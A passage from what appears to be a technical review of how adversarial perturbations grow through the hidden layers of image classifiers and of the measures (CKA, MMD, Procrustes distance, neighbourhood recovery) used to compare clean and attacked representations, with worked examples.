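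The deviation rose at different points under the three attacks. It climbed most smoothly under the basic iterative method. Under the fast gradient sign method, it jumped between the logits and the next checkpoint. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, it jumped only at the last checkpoint, which records the predicted class, as one would expect from an attack that stops just past the decision boundary. For example, if the probabilities of cat and dog go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.49 and 0.51, they shift by a distance of 0.65, but the predicted class changes from cat to dog, which counts as a distance of 1.41, the same as for any other error.

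The Carlini and Wagner attack also produced the smallest deviations in the intermediate layers, though this may only reflect a smaller change to the input. Steinberg and Munro did not score random noise or another benign control, so their profiles alone do not show that the rise is specific to attacks. The noise comparisons by Rothauge and colleagues and Liao and colleagues provide that evidence.

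Results from other networks are less consistent. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019), the perturbation grew through the convolutional layers by cosine distance but not by a Euclidean measure. The pattern reversed in the fully connected layers at the end, where every output depends on every input, though one ResNet was a partial exception. The part of the network where the perturbation appears to grow therefore depends on the measure used.

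Cianfarani and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole sets of images rather than single images. A score of 1 means the clean and attacked sets have the same pattern of similarities between images. They attacked a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and ResNets on two subsets of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent. In ordinary networks, CKA stayed high through a sizeable share of the early layers, up to a third on the ImageNet subsets, and fell to nearly zero by the last layer.

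Part of the difference between this apparently sudden change and the gradual one Steinberg and Munro found comes from the scores used. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, and a cosine changes very little while the angle is small. If an attack altered the table by 10% of its overall size, CKA would fall by only about 0.005. A deviation that grows steadily from a very small start can therefore leave CKA flat for many layers and then appear to lower it suddenly.

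In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, clean and attacked representations stayed similar almost to the end and diverged only in about the last ten layers. Cianfarani and colleagues count every convolution, normalisation step and activation function as a layer, so ten layers are only a small part of the network. The attack still reduced the adversarially trained Wide ResNet's accuracy from 87.6% on clean test images to 44.2% on attacked ones. Wider versions showed more divergence between the representations of clean and attacked images.

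*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows that attacked images produce scattered activations in the middle of a ResNet-50, in irrelevant parts of the picture. It also notes that the amount of this noise is difficult to compare between networks when their architecture or training differs.

#### Gradual growth or a few large steps?

More recently, Yun and colleagues measured how much the deviation grows from one layer to the next in 12 combinations of dataset and network. Growth exceeded the reference level for harmless changes at one or more steps in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the sum of all the growth factors. Yun and colleagues take these results as support for their hypothesis that attacks cause a few large shifts, and they built a detector based on that hypothesis.

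The 70% figure probably overstates how concentrated the growth is, because the calculation adds growth factors that should be multiplied. For example, if nine steps each double the squared difference and a tenth multiplies it by 20, the tenth accounts for 53% of the sum of the factors. But the other nine steps together multiply the squared difference by 512, far more than the tenth step does.

The comparison with harmless changes also has a weakness. Cropping or flipping a photograph changes its pixels a great deal, so the difference has much less room to grow than one that starts as an imperceptible perturbation. This may explain some of the gap between 87.5% and 3.6%. Random noise matched in size to the perturbation, as in the experiment by Rothauge and colleagues, would be a fairer control.

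### Can the original class survive in the middle layers?

A rising deviation suggests that an attacked image of a cat looks less and less like a cat as it passes through the network. To test this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a separate linear probe on each hidden layer of a ResNet-152, a much deeper network from the same family as the ResNet-18. Each probe is a single linear layer that predicts the class from that hidden layer's activations. They kept the network itself fixed.

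They then attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255, to make the full network predict a chosen wrong class. In all but the last few layers, the probes were only slightly less accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones. The probability they gave to the attacker's class rose only at the very end of the network. For example, if the attack made the full network classify a dog as a car, the probes in the middle layers still predicted dog.

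Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes themselves, one layer at a time. The accuracy of the targeted probe fell to zero, but probes far from it kept working. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. An attack on an early layer can leave later ones unharmed, even though everything they receive has passed through it, because they do not have to use its activations in the same way as the probe did. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a related workshop paper, describes the same pattern in the same kind of network, so it adds little independent evidence.

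Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that combines predictions from several layers, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found it less robust than they first claimed.

#### How distance can grow while the class stays readable

A small example shows how both findings can hold at once. Suppose a middle layer has two activations, and clean cat images cluster around (6, 0) and clean dog images around (0, 10), so either activation is enough to tell the clean classes apart. If an attack moves a cat image from (6, 0) to (6, 9), the shift is large, at more than three quarters of the distance between the two clusters.

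A linear probe that relies on the first activation still gives the right answer, because 6 is a typical value for a cat. If the network's later layers rely on the second activation, they will treat the image as a dog. So the probe's success shows that the layer still contains information about the original class, but not that the network uses it.

In the same example, the label depends on the method. The altered cat is 9 from the centre of the cat cluster and about 6.1 from the centre of the dog cluster. A method that uses the nearest clean images would therefore label it a dog, while the probe labels it a cat at the same layer.

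In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) got a much bleaker result when they attacked a VGG16, an older convolutional network, and classified the representations at four depths by their nearest clean neighbours.

| Layer | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 98.9% | 44.5% |
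| 10 | 98.2% | 26.4% |
| 13 | 96.8% | 23.3% |

These figures are for the fast gradient sign method. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy had already fallen to 18.5% at layer 7, so by this measure most of the attacked images were misclassified well before the end of the network.

The two experiments differ in their data and perturbation budgets as well as in how they read the class. Asadi and colleagues used handwritten digits and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 that Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed, so the deviation starts out larger at the input. The class information that survives in the ResNet-152 may therefore depend on the perturbation being small, and there is no reason to expect it at every budget.

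*FDA*, by Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, gives some support to Fort and Lakshminarayanan using feature inversion, a different method that searches for a picture whose representation matches a given one. They attacked images with projected gradient descent, using a similarly small budget, and inverted the images' late-layer representations in ImageNet classifiers. The resulting pictures looked remarkably like those from the clean images.

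### Attacks aimed at the hidden layers

All the profiles so far come from attacks designed to cause an error at the output. These attacks are not optimized to disturb the middle layers more than that error requires. An attacker with a different goal can produce a very different profile with a perturbation of the same size.

Ganeshan and colleagues designed their feature disruptive attack to damage every layer. At each position in a layer's feature grids, they take the activations above the average as support for the current prediction. The attack then searches for a perturbation that weakens those activations and strengthens the others, at all the layers together. They compared it with three versions of projected gradient descent on 1,000 images, giving every attack ten steps and a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. In PNASNet, another ImageNet classifier, the cosine distance between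 clean and attacked representations was much higher for the feature disruptive attack across the layers. For two other networks they report the cosine distance at the layer just before the logits:

| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, away from the predicted class | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gradient descent, with Carlini and Wagner's objective | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Gradient descent, towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.49 |
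| Feature disruptive attack | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Each column holds distances from one layer of one network, so its raw scores can be compared directly. In ResNet-152, changing the objective more than doubled the deviation, from 0.37 to 0.81. In Inception v3, the differences were much smaller, and the feature disruptive attack produced the largest deviation by only a small margin.

An attacker can also pick out one layer. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an image $x'$ that an ordinary attack has already produced, and choose a layer $l$. They then look for a new image $x''$, within the same pixel budget, that pushes the representation further in the same direction. In symbols, they maximise the dot product

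$$\big(\phi_l(x'')-\phi_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)\big).$$

The result was measured by dividing the new shift at each layer by the old one. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the profile of these ratios depended on the targeted layer, and for some targets it peaked clearly in the middle of the network.

The extra disturbance mainly affected how well the attack worked on other networks. Huang and colleagues targeted the fifth of seven recording points, the last one that still gave a peak, and showed the resulting images to a different network, a DenseNet-121. Its accuracy was 45.8% under the ordinary iterated attack and 27.7% under the modified one. On the ResNet-18, where they measured the deviation, the modified attack was slightly weaker, leaving an accuracy of 7.6% instead of 3.3%, even though it moved the middle layers further.

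#### Drift in systems with memory

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that act over time. It tests agents that control simulated robots from camera images. These agents use a world model, a network that compresses the images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change. The latent state consists of $z_t$, which describes the current moment, and $h_t$, which carries memory from one moment to the next.

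One of their five attacks, latent drift, chooses the perturbation that maximises the paired deviation in the latent state, measured as the sum of the squared Euclidean distances of $z_t$ and $h_t$ from their clean values.

Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks on four agents and 20 tasks, which gives 80 combinations. Latent drift, the attack that causes the largest deviation, did the most damage in only four of them. An attack that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32, and one that made its choice of actions more random did the most in 28. All five attacks reduced performance much more than random noise did.

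In a system with memory, the deviation can carry over from one moment to the next as well as from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues found that attacking only the first half of a task generally did more damage than attacking only the second half, even with the same number of altered frames. They attribute this to errors that persist in the latent state after the attack stops. That is likely part of the cause, but a robot arm that the attack has pushed off course also starts the second half in a worse position, and their experiment does not separate the two effects. Altering every second frame still did substantial damage. When they altered only every fourth or sixth frame, performance was close to its level under random noise, which suggests that a few clean frames in a row can undo most of the deviation in the latent state.

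## How can a set of perturbed inputs be compared with a clean set?

An average of paired deviations measures how far the images' representations moved at a layer, but not whether they moved together. Suppose an attack shifts each of 1,000 representations by a distance of 5. The average is 5 whether they all shift in the same direction, which preserves the distances among them, or each shifts in its own direction, which may leave former neighbours far apart.

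Researchers compare the representations of attacked and clean images as two whole sets. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities within each set. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares where the two sets lie in representation space. Neighbourhood recovery is the share of attacked images whose nearest clean neighbours still include their own original.

### Linear CKA, step by step

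*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing representations, mainly those of different networks. To study an attack, a researcher uses CKA to compare a single network's representations of clean and attacked images. Let $X$ hold the clean representations of $n$ images at one layer, with one row per image and one column per activation. Let $Y$ hold the representations of the attacked images in the same order. Computing linear CKA takes four steps.

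1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column.
2. Calculate $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of images $i$ and $j$. It is positive if they differ from the average image in similar directions, and negative if they differ in opposite ones.
3. Multiply each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $L$, and add up the products.
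4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that the score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two tables are the same up to scale.

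For example, four clean images might have the representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An attack moves the third representation onto the first and the fourth onto the second, so the dot product of the first and third rises from 0 to 1. The products in step 3 add up to 8, and the two tables have sizes $\sqrt{8}$ and 4, so CKA is $8/(4\sqrt{8})$, or about 0.71.

CKA measures whether images that were alike before the attack are still alike after it, and whether those that differed still differ. It doesn't measure how far any image has moved. Some versions replace the dot product used in linear CKA with another similarity function, but Kornblith and colleagues found this made little difference in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear form.

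### MMD and the permutation test

MMD does not use the pairing between attacked images and their originals. It treats the two sets as samples from two distributions and measures how far apart those distributions are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest gap that any function in a certain family can produce between its average over one distribution and its average over the other. A similarity function called a kernel determines the family, and the kernel also makes the gap easy to estimate:

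$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\bar k(X,X)+\bar k(Y,Y)-2\,\bar k(X,Y).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within the clean set and within the attacked set, including each image's similarity to itself. The last term, $\bar k(X,Y)$, is the average similarity over all pairs of one clean and one attacked image.

If the kernel is the dot product, MMD is the distance between the means of the two sets. Suppose half of the clean images have an activation of −1 and half have 1, and an attack moves them all to 0. The means are equal, so this version of MMD is 0. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|_2^2/2\sigma^2)$, also responds to changes in spread and shape. With $\sigma = 1$, it gives a squared MMD of about 0.35 in this example. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that characteristic kernels, which include the Gaussian, can distinguish any two probability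 distributions if there are enough samples.

A squared MMD of 0.35 means little on its own. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels are not comparable, and a Gaussian kernel with a different width $\sigma$ is a different kernel. Ismalej and colleagues choose $\sigma$ separately for each combination of network and attack, based on the median distance between points, so they can't rank their networks by MMD directly. They use a permutation test instead:

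1. Calculate MMD between the clean and attacked sets.
2. Pool all the points, shuffle them, and split them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Calculate MMD between these random sets, and repeat the shuffle many times (Ismalej and colleagues use 1,000).
4. Find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

A small p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ, but it doesn't measure how much, because with enough images even a tiny shift will produce a small p-value. With very few images, the p-value can't be small however large the shift is. For example, three clean and three attacked images can be split in 20 ways, and swapping the two groups leaves MMD unchanged, so the p-value can't go below 0.1.

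*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that the test keeps its stated error rate at any sample size if the points are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels would make no difference if the two distributions were the same. Paired data break this condition. Ismalej and colleagues compare 1,000 images with altered versions of the same images, so each altered point starts out near its original. Shuffling the labels puts both members of many pairs in the same set, which makes the two shuffled sets less alike than the real ones. A weak attack therefore gives a p-value near 1, whereas two independent samples from one distribution would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ismalej and colleagues read values near 1 as a sign that the attack left the representation essentially unchanged. That is reasonable as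 a rough guide, but the test will miss some real shifts. Using different images for the two sets or swapping labels only within pairs would avoid the problem.

Dependence among the attacked images can cause the opposite error, in which the ordinary test produces too many false positives. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who makes four altered versions of each photograph. These versions are not independent of one another. Their paper corrects for this with a wild bootstrap, which replaces the shuffling with random weights that allow for dependence between samples.

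Earlier researchers had found that MMD could not detect adversarial images. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the use of a Gaussian kernel on the pixels without tuning its width. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, it failed again. It succeeded when they built a kernel from a classifier's late-layer representations and tuned it to separate clean and attacked images. The attacked images did come from a different distribution, but the difference was much easier to detect inside the network than in the pixels.

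### Neighbourhood recovery

Ismalej and colleagues measure neighbourhood recovery by checking whether an attacked image's original is among its $k = 10$ nearest neighbours in a set of 1,000 clean images. An attacked image that landed near a random clean one would pass this check about 1% of the time.

This score measures whether an attack moved images out of their immediate surroundings. It depends only on the order of distances, so multiplying all the activations by 10 doesn't change it, but packing the clean images more densely can. Suppose clean images lie along a line at intervals of 1, and an attack moves one of them 3.2 along the line. Six other clean images are now closer to it than its original is, so it passes. With twice as many clean images, at intervals of 0.5, twelve would be closer and it would fail. Recovery rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of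 clean images, or the same ratio of $k$ to that number.

In a dense set, a small shift can move an image past many neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues trained some networks against an $L_\infty$ attack and tested them on three attacks, taking all measurements on their three-dimensional map. At the largest budget, the average normalised deviation was 0.233, less than a quarter of the typical distance between clean images, but only 30% of the attacked images still had their originals among their ten nearest neighbours.

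### Two attacks that leave CKA at 1

Centering removes any shift that all the attacked images share. If an attack adds the same vector $c$ to every representation, each column's mean changes by the same amount as its entries, so subtracting the mean in step 1 cancels the shift. The clean and attacked matrices are identical after centering, so CKA is 1 however large $c$ is.

For instance, suppose a layer places cats at (0, 0) and dogs at (10, 0), and an attack adds (10, 0) to everything. The cats now lie where the dogs were, so the rest of the network labels them as dogs. The dogs have moved to (20, 0) and are probably still labelled as dogs. Every cat is misclassified and every paired deviation is 10, but CKA is 1.

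CKA also doesn't change if the whole attacked set rotates. A rotation multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ for which $QQ^\top$ is the identity, so if $Y = XQ$,

$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

Suppose three classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with cats at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and ships at (−0.5, −0.87). An attack that rotates the layer's representations by 120 degrees moves cats to where dogs were, dogs to where ships were, and ships to where cats were, so every predicted label is wrong. Each image has moved by 1.73, the distance between two classes, and the normalised deviation is 1.5 if the classes are equally common and tightly clustered. CKA is still 1 because the rotation doesn't change the distances between images.

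The same can happen with more classes. If ten class centres are all equally far apart, rotation and reflection can rearrange them into any order the attacker chooses.

MMD detects the shared shift but not the cycle. If the three clusters match in size and shape, the attacked set occupies the same three regions as the clean set, so MMD is near 0. Neighbourhood recovery is 0 in the cycle if each class has at least ten clean images, because the ten nearest neighbours of an attacked cat image are then all dog images.

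Cianfarani and colleagues saw CKA fall to nearly zero in the last layers of ordinary networks under attack, so real attacks do not simply rotate the representations, which would leave CKA unchanged. High scores, such as those they found through most of the layers of adversarially trained networks, are harder to interpret. A high CKA shows that the pattern of similarities between images survived, but their representations may still have moved together.

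### Should a rotation count when the network is the same?

Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotations because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features in a different order. Activation 37 in one may correspond to activation 210 in the other, and a measure that treated these two networks as different would be of little use for comparing them. Reordering the columns is a special case of the rotations and reflections that leave CKA unchanged.

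The reason doesn't apply to clean and attacked images in one network, because activation 37 is the same unit for both and feeds the same weights in the next layer. If the attack rotates the representations, those weights do not rotate with them, so the next layer's output changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a classifier's outputs, where each column stands for a fixed class. A measure that ignores the order of the columns would treat two networks as equivalent even if they were certain of different classes. Hidden activations have no class labels, but their roles are just as fixed within a single network.

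The Procrustes distance makes the effect of rotation easy to separate. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F.$$

Without the rotation, the Procrustes distance becomes $\|X-Y\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared paired deviations. Comparing the two distances shows how much of an attack's effect is a collective rotation. In the example with three classes, taking one image from each class gives a sum of squared deviations of 9 and a squared Procrustes distance of 0.

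The cosine between $X$ and $Y$, instead of between $K$ and $L$, also gives a score on a fixed scale. It keeps CKA's normalisation but not its invariance to rotation. For the cycle of three classes, the score is −0.5.

#### Changes in the smaller components

Linear CKA also gives most of its weight to the top principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the component's weight depends on $\lambda_i^2$, so a component with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much.

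Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each, so the small components hold almost half of the total variance. If an attack erased all 99, CKA would still be 0.995. The squared Procrustes distance, with both matrices scaled to length 1, would be 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real network. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once a measure's score exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. They also trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative from the remaining components, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

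| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA, which looks for the most strongly correlated directions in the two sets, was the most sensitive measure, but it rated the same layer in two differently initialised models as less alike than any two layers within one model. Procrustes distance performed consistently well across Ding and colleagues' tests, although in one set of cases no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

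Their underlying idea is that a similarity score should track what the network does. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such scores, similarly tests whether they follow differences in models' predictions. For attacks, the natural test compares the score with the share of predicted labels that changed. CKA can fail this test completely, as the rotated triangle shows.

### When only some of the images move

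CKA can also fall sharply when very little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when part of a set stays still and the rest moves in one direction. Let $S$ be the part that stays, $\rho$ its share of the images, and $m_S$ its mean. Move all the other images by a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows without limit, CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

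$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|_2^2}{\text{average of }\|x\|_2^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 components, and less if a few dominate. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same whether or not the move affects the network's answers.

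In the extreme case, $S$ is a single image. Because shared shifts don't change CKA, moving every image except one has the same effect as moving that one image the opposite way. With 10,000 images, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1/9,999. If the image is at a typical distance from the mean, the middle term is 1. With an effective dimension of 100, the limit is then 10/9,999, or about 0.001, which indicates almost no similarity even though the two sets differ in only one of their 10,000 members.

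CKA approaches this limit only when the image moves very far. If the representations are spread evenly over 100 directions, one image must move about 32 times the typical distance from the mean to bring CKA down to two-thirds. Davari and colleagues also needed a large move when they tested this on a real network's representations.

A larger group of images can lower CKA by moving much less. This case is more realistic, because many attacks succeed on only some images. Suppose an attack moves a random tenth of the images by the typical distance from the mean and leaves the rest unchanged. In the same evenly spread layer, CKA falls to about 0.71 if the moved images all go in one direction, and to about 0.91 if they go in random directions. The success rate and average paired deviation are the same in both cases. Successful targeted attacks all push images towards one class, so they may well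 produce lower CKA scores than untargeted attacks with the same success rate and average paired deviation.

Davari and colleagues showed that such moves can be harmless. They took a network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images from just before the output and moved an entire class further from the boundaries separating it from the others. CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could label both the original and altered sets with more than 90% accuracy.

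They then retrained a network to keep its outputs the same while making its CKA map, a table of the CKA between every pair of layers, match a chosen target. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers all looked alike and 85.4% for one whose layers looked as different as possible. Versions with maps shaped like a Christmas tree or a sword had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, they found that training had pushed some images from one class far away from everything else. The training goals did not require this shift, but it is the kind that their theorem describes.

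These experiments changed the network and compared its layers on clean images, so they don't show that ordinary attacks distort CKA to the same degree. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures together, especially when a researcher doesn't know or control the network's training.

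*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) introduces the triplet similarity index. For every three images, it checks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The index is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both sets, and it is about 0.5 for unrelated sets. Outliers can't dominate it, because moving one image out of 10,000 changes it by at most 0.0003, however far the image moves. But the index uses only distances within each set, so, like CKA, it gives a perfect score when all the representations are shifted by the same amount in the same direction or rotated together.

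### Too few images and too many activations

CKA is biased upward when a layer has more activations than there are images. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold each image's similarity to itself. In a very wide layer, the activation vectors of unrelated images are nearly at right angles, so their dot products are small compared with the diagonal entries. This makes the two tables look alike even if the images in one are unrelated to those in the other.

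Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with matrices of random numbers. They kept one matrix at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and widened the other from 10 columns to 250,000, and CKA rose steadily although the two were unrelated. They also give an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data. For two matrices with $P$ columns each and $n$ rows, it simplifies to $P/(P+n+1)$. The table applies it to four layer widths from Steinberg and Munro's ResNet-18:

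| Activations in the layer | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 8,192 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 images, CKA between two sets of pure noise would fall from 0.98 in the early layers to 0.01 at the logits. A researcher could easily mistake this for an attack having more effect in deeper layers. The fall is smaller in real networks because their activations are strongly correlated, so the chance level depends more on effective dimension than on width. If a layer's activations vary in only about 100 directions, the chance level with 1,000 images is about 0.09, however wide the layer is. Small batches are still a problem, since with 100 images the chance level in that layer would be about 0.5.

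#### Debiased CKA

The usual correction sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero and adjusts the centering to match. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the uncentred tables without their diagonals, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, the numerator of CKA becomes

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

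The two terms in the denominator change in the same way. The resulting score, debiased CKA, can range from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data.

Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on image classifiers and recordings of brain activity from people who had viewed the same photographs. Ordinary CKA gave high scores that barely changed when the researchers shuffled the brain recordings so they no longer matched the photographs. Debiased CKA gave about 0 for the shuffled recordings. For the correctly matched recordings, it showed a small positive similarity in fMRI scans and none in magnetic recordings (MEG).

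The correction removes most, but not all, of the bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning a formula whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. One source of bias is dividing by an estimate. Suppose the true numerator and denominator are both 2, so the ratio should be 1. If the estimated denominator is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it is correct on average, but the ratio averages about 1.33, the mean of 2/1 and 2/3.

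Their alternative, the centered kernel distance, subtracts instead of dividing. Its square is the average squared difference between matching entries of the two centred similarity tables, and it does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks as the number of images grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the images are. Like CKA, the distance stays the same when all the activations are shifted or rotated together. But it has no fixed upper limit and depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying a layer's activations by 10 makes the distance 100 times larger. Xiong and colleagues claim only that researchers can estimate it more reliably from limited data, not that it is generally better than other measures.

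#### Calibrating a score against chance

A more general approach is to measure the chance level directly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the rows of one set so that its images no longer match those in the other, recalculate the score, and repeat. They take a high percentile of these shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$. They set any unshuffled score below $\tau$ to 0 and rescale the rest so that a perfect score is still 1. If CKA is 0.92 and $\tau$ is 0.89, the calibrated score is $(0.92-0.89)/(1-0.89)$, or about 0.27.

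The method works for any similarity score and also corrects for searching through layers. Reporting only the highest score from many pairs of layers inflates the result, so Gröger and colleagues take the highest score from each shuffle as well. The same correction would apply to a study that reports only the layer where an attack did the most damage. When Gröger and colleagues recalibrated earlier evidence that large networks are converging on similar representations, most of the apparent convergence in measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which images are near neighbours remained.

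For attacks, this calibration tests only whether the attacked images retain any relationship to their originals. In the early layers, they nearly always do after an imperceptible change. To find out whether the attack did more than a harmless change would, a researcher still needs a benign control, such as noise of the same size, measured on the same images with the same formula.

Two studies that both report CKA may have used different formulas. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code behind five studies and found 12 different versions of CKA. The versions differed in the kernel, the bias correction and the final conversion to a score. They gave widely different results on the same data, and no simple conversion turned one version's scores into another's.

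### Choosing a measure

The table shows how each measure responds to three changes. The entries for the first two changes assume several tight clusters of the same size and shape, each with at least ten images.

| Measure | All images shift together, a long way | Three equidistant classes swap in a cycle | One image in 10,000 moves extremely far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median paired deviation | Rises | Rises | Hardly changes |
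| CKA | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Falls to about 0.001 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, centred and scaled | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 | Rises almost to its maximum of 2 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width | Rises | Stays near 0 | Hardly changes |
| Neighbourhood recovery | Falls | Falls to 0 | Hardly changes |

If the originals are available and the network is the same, paired deviation and neighbourhood recovery are the best starting point. Both respond to the shared shift and to the cycle, and a single image can't distort either much. Recovery also gives information about local crowding, which a distance alone doesn't. CKA is a useful supplement. If the paired deviation is large and CKA is high, the images have probably moved together. If the deviation is large and CKA is low, the attack has broken up the pattern of similarities or moved one group of images away from the rest.

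Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the better choice for testing whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as clean data when the unperturbed originals are missing. It works best on the network's representations, with a tuned kernel and a clean set that doesn't include the originals of the attacked images. It can't identify which inputs in the batch are responsible for a difference.

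CKA and Procrustes distance are most useful for comparing two networks, such as an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one, on the same images, because that comparison needs a measure that ignores rotation. Procrustes distance is more sensitive than CKA to changes in the smaller components. The debiased version of CKA with a shuffled control is safer, and recalculating it without the few most extreme images will show whether they determine the result. For estimating a difference with a margin of error from a limited number of images, the centered kernel distance has the firmest statistical basis.

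## Does a small deviation mean that a network is robust?

For the last layer, we can calculate exactly how large a deviation the prediction can withstand. Let $\phi$ be the representation just before the logits. The final layer gives class $c$ the logit $w_c\cdot\phi + b_c$, where $w_c$ is that class's weight vector and $b_c$ its offset. If the network predicts class $p$, its margin over a rival class $q$ is the difference between their logits:

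$$m = (w_p-w_q)\cdot\phi + (b_p-b_q).$$

An attack that displaces the representation by $\Delta$ changes this margin by $(w_p-w_q)\cdot\Delta$. Class $q$ overtakes $p$ only if the change is negative and larger in size than $m$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so $q$ can overtake $p$ only if

$$\|\Delta\|_2 > \frac{m}{\|w_p-w_q\|_2}.$$

If the margin is 4 and the weight difference has length 2, no displacement shorter than 2 can flip the prediction to $q$, but a displacement of length 10 at right angles to the weight difference leaves the margin at 4.

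The image's tolerance is the smallest of these limits over all rival classes. It need not be the runner-up's limit. If a third class trails by 5 but its weight difference has length 5, a displacement just over 1 can raise its score above the predicted class's.

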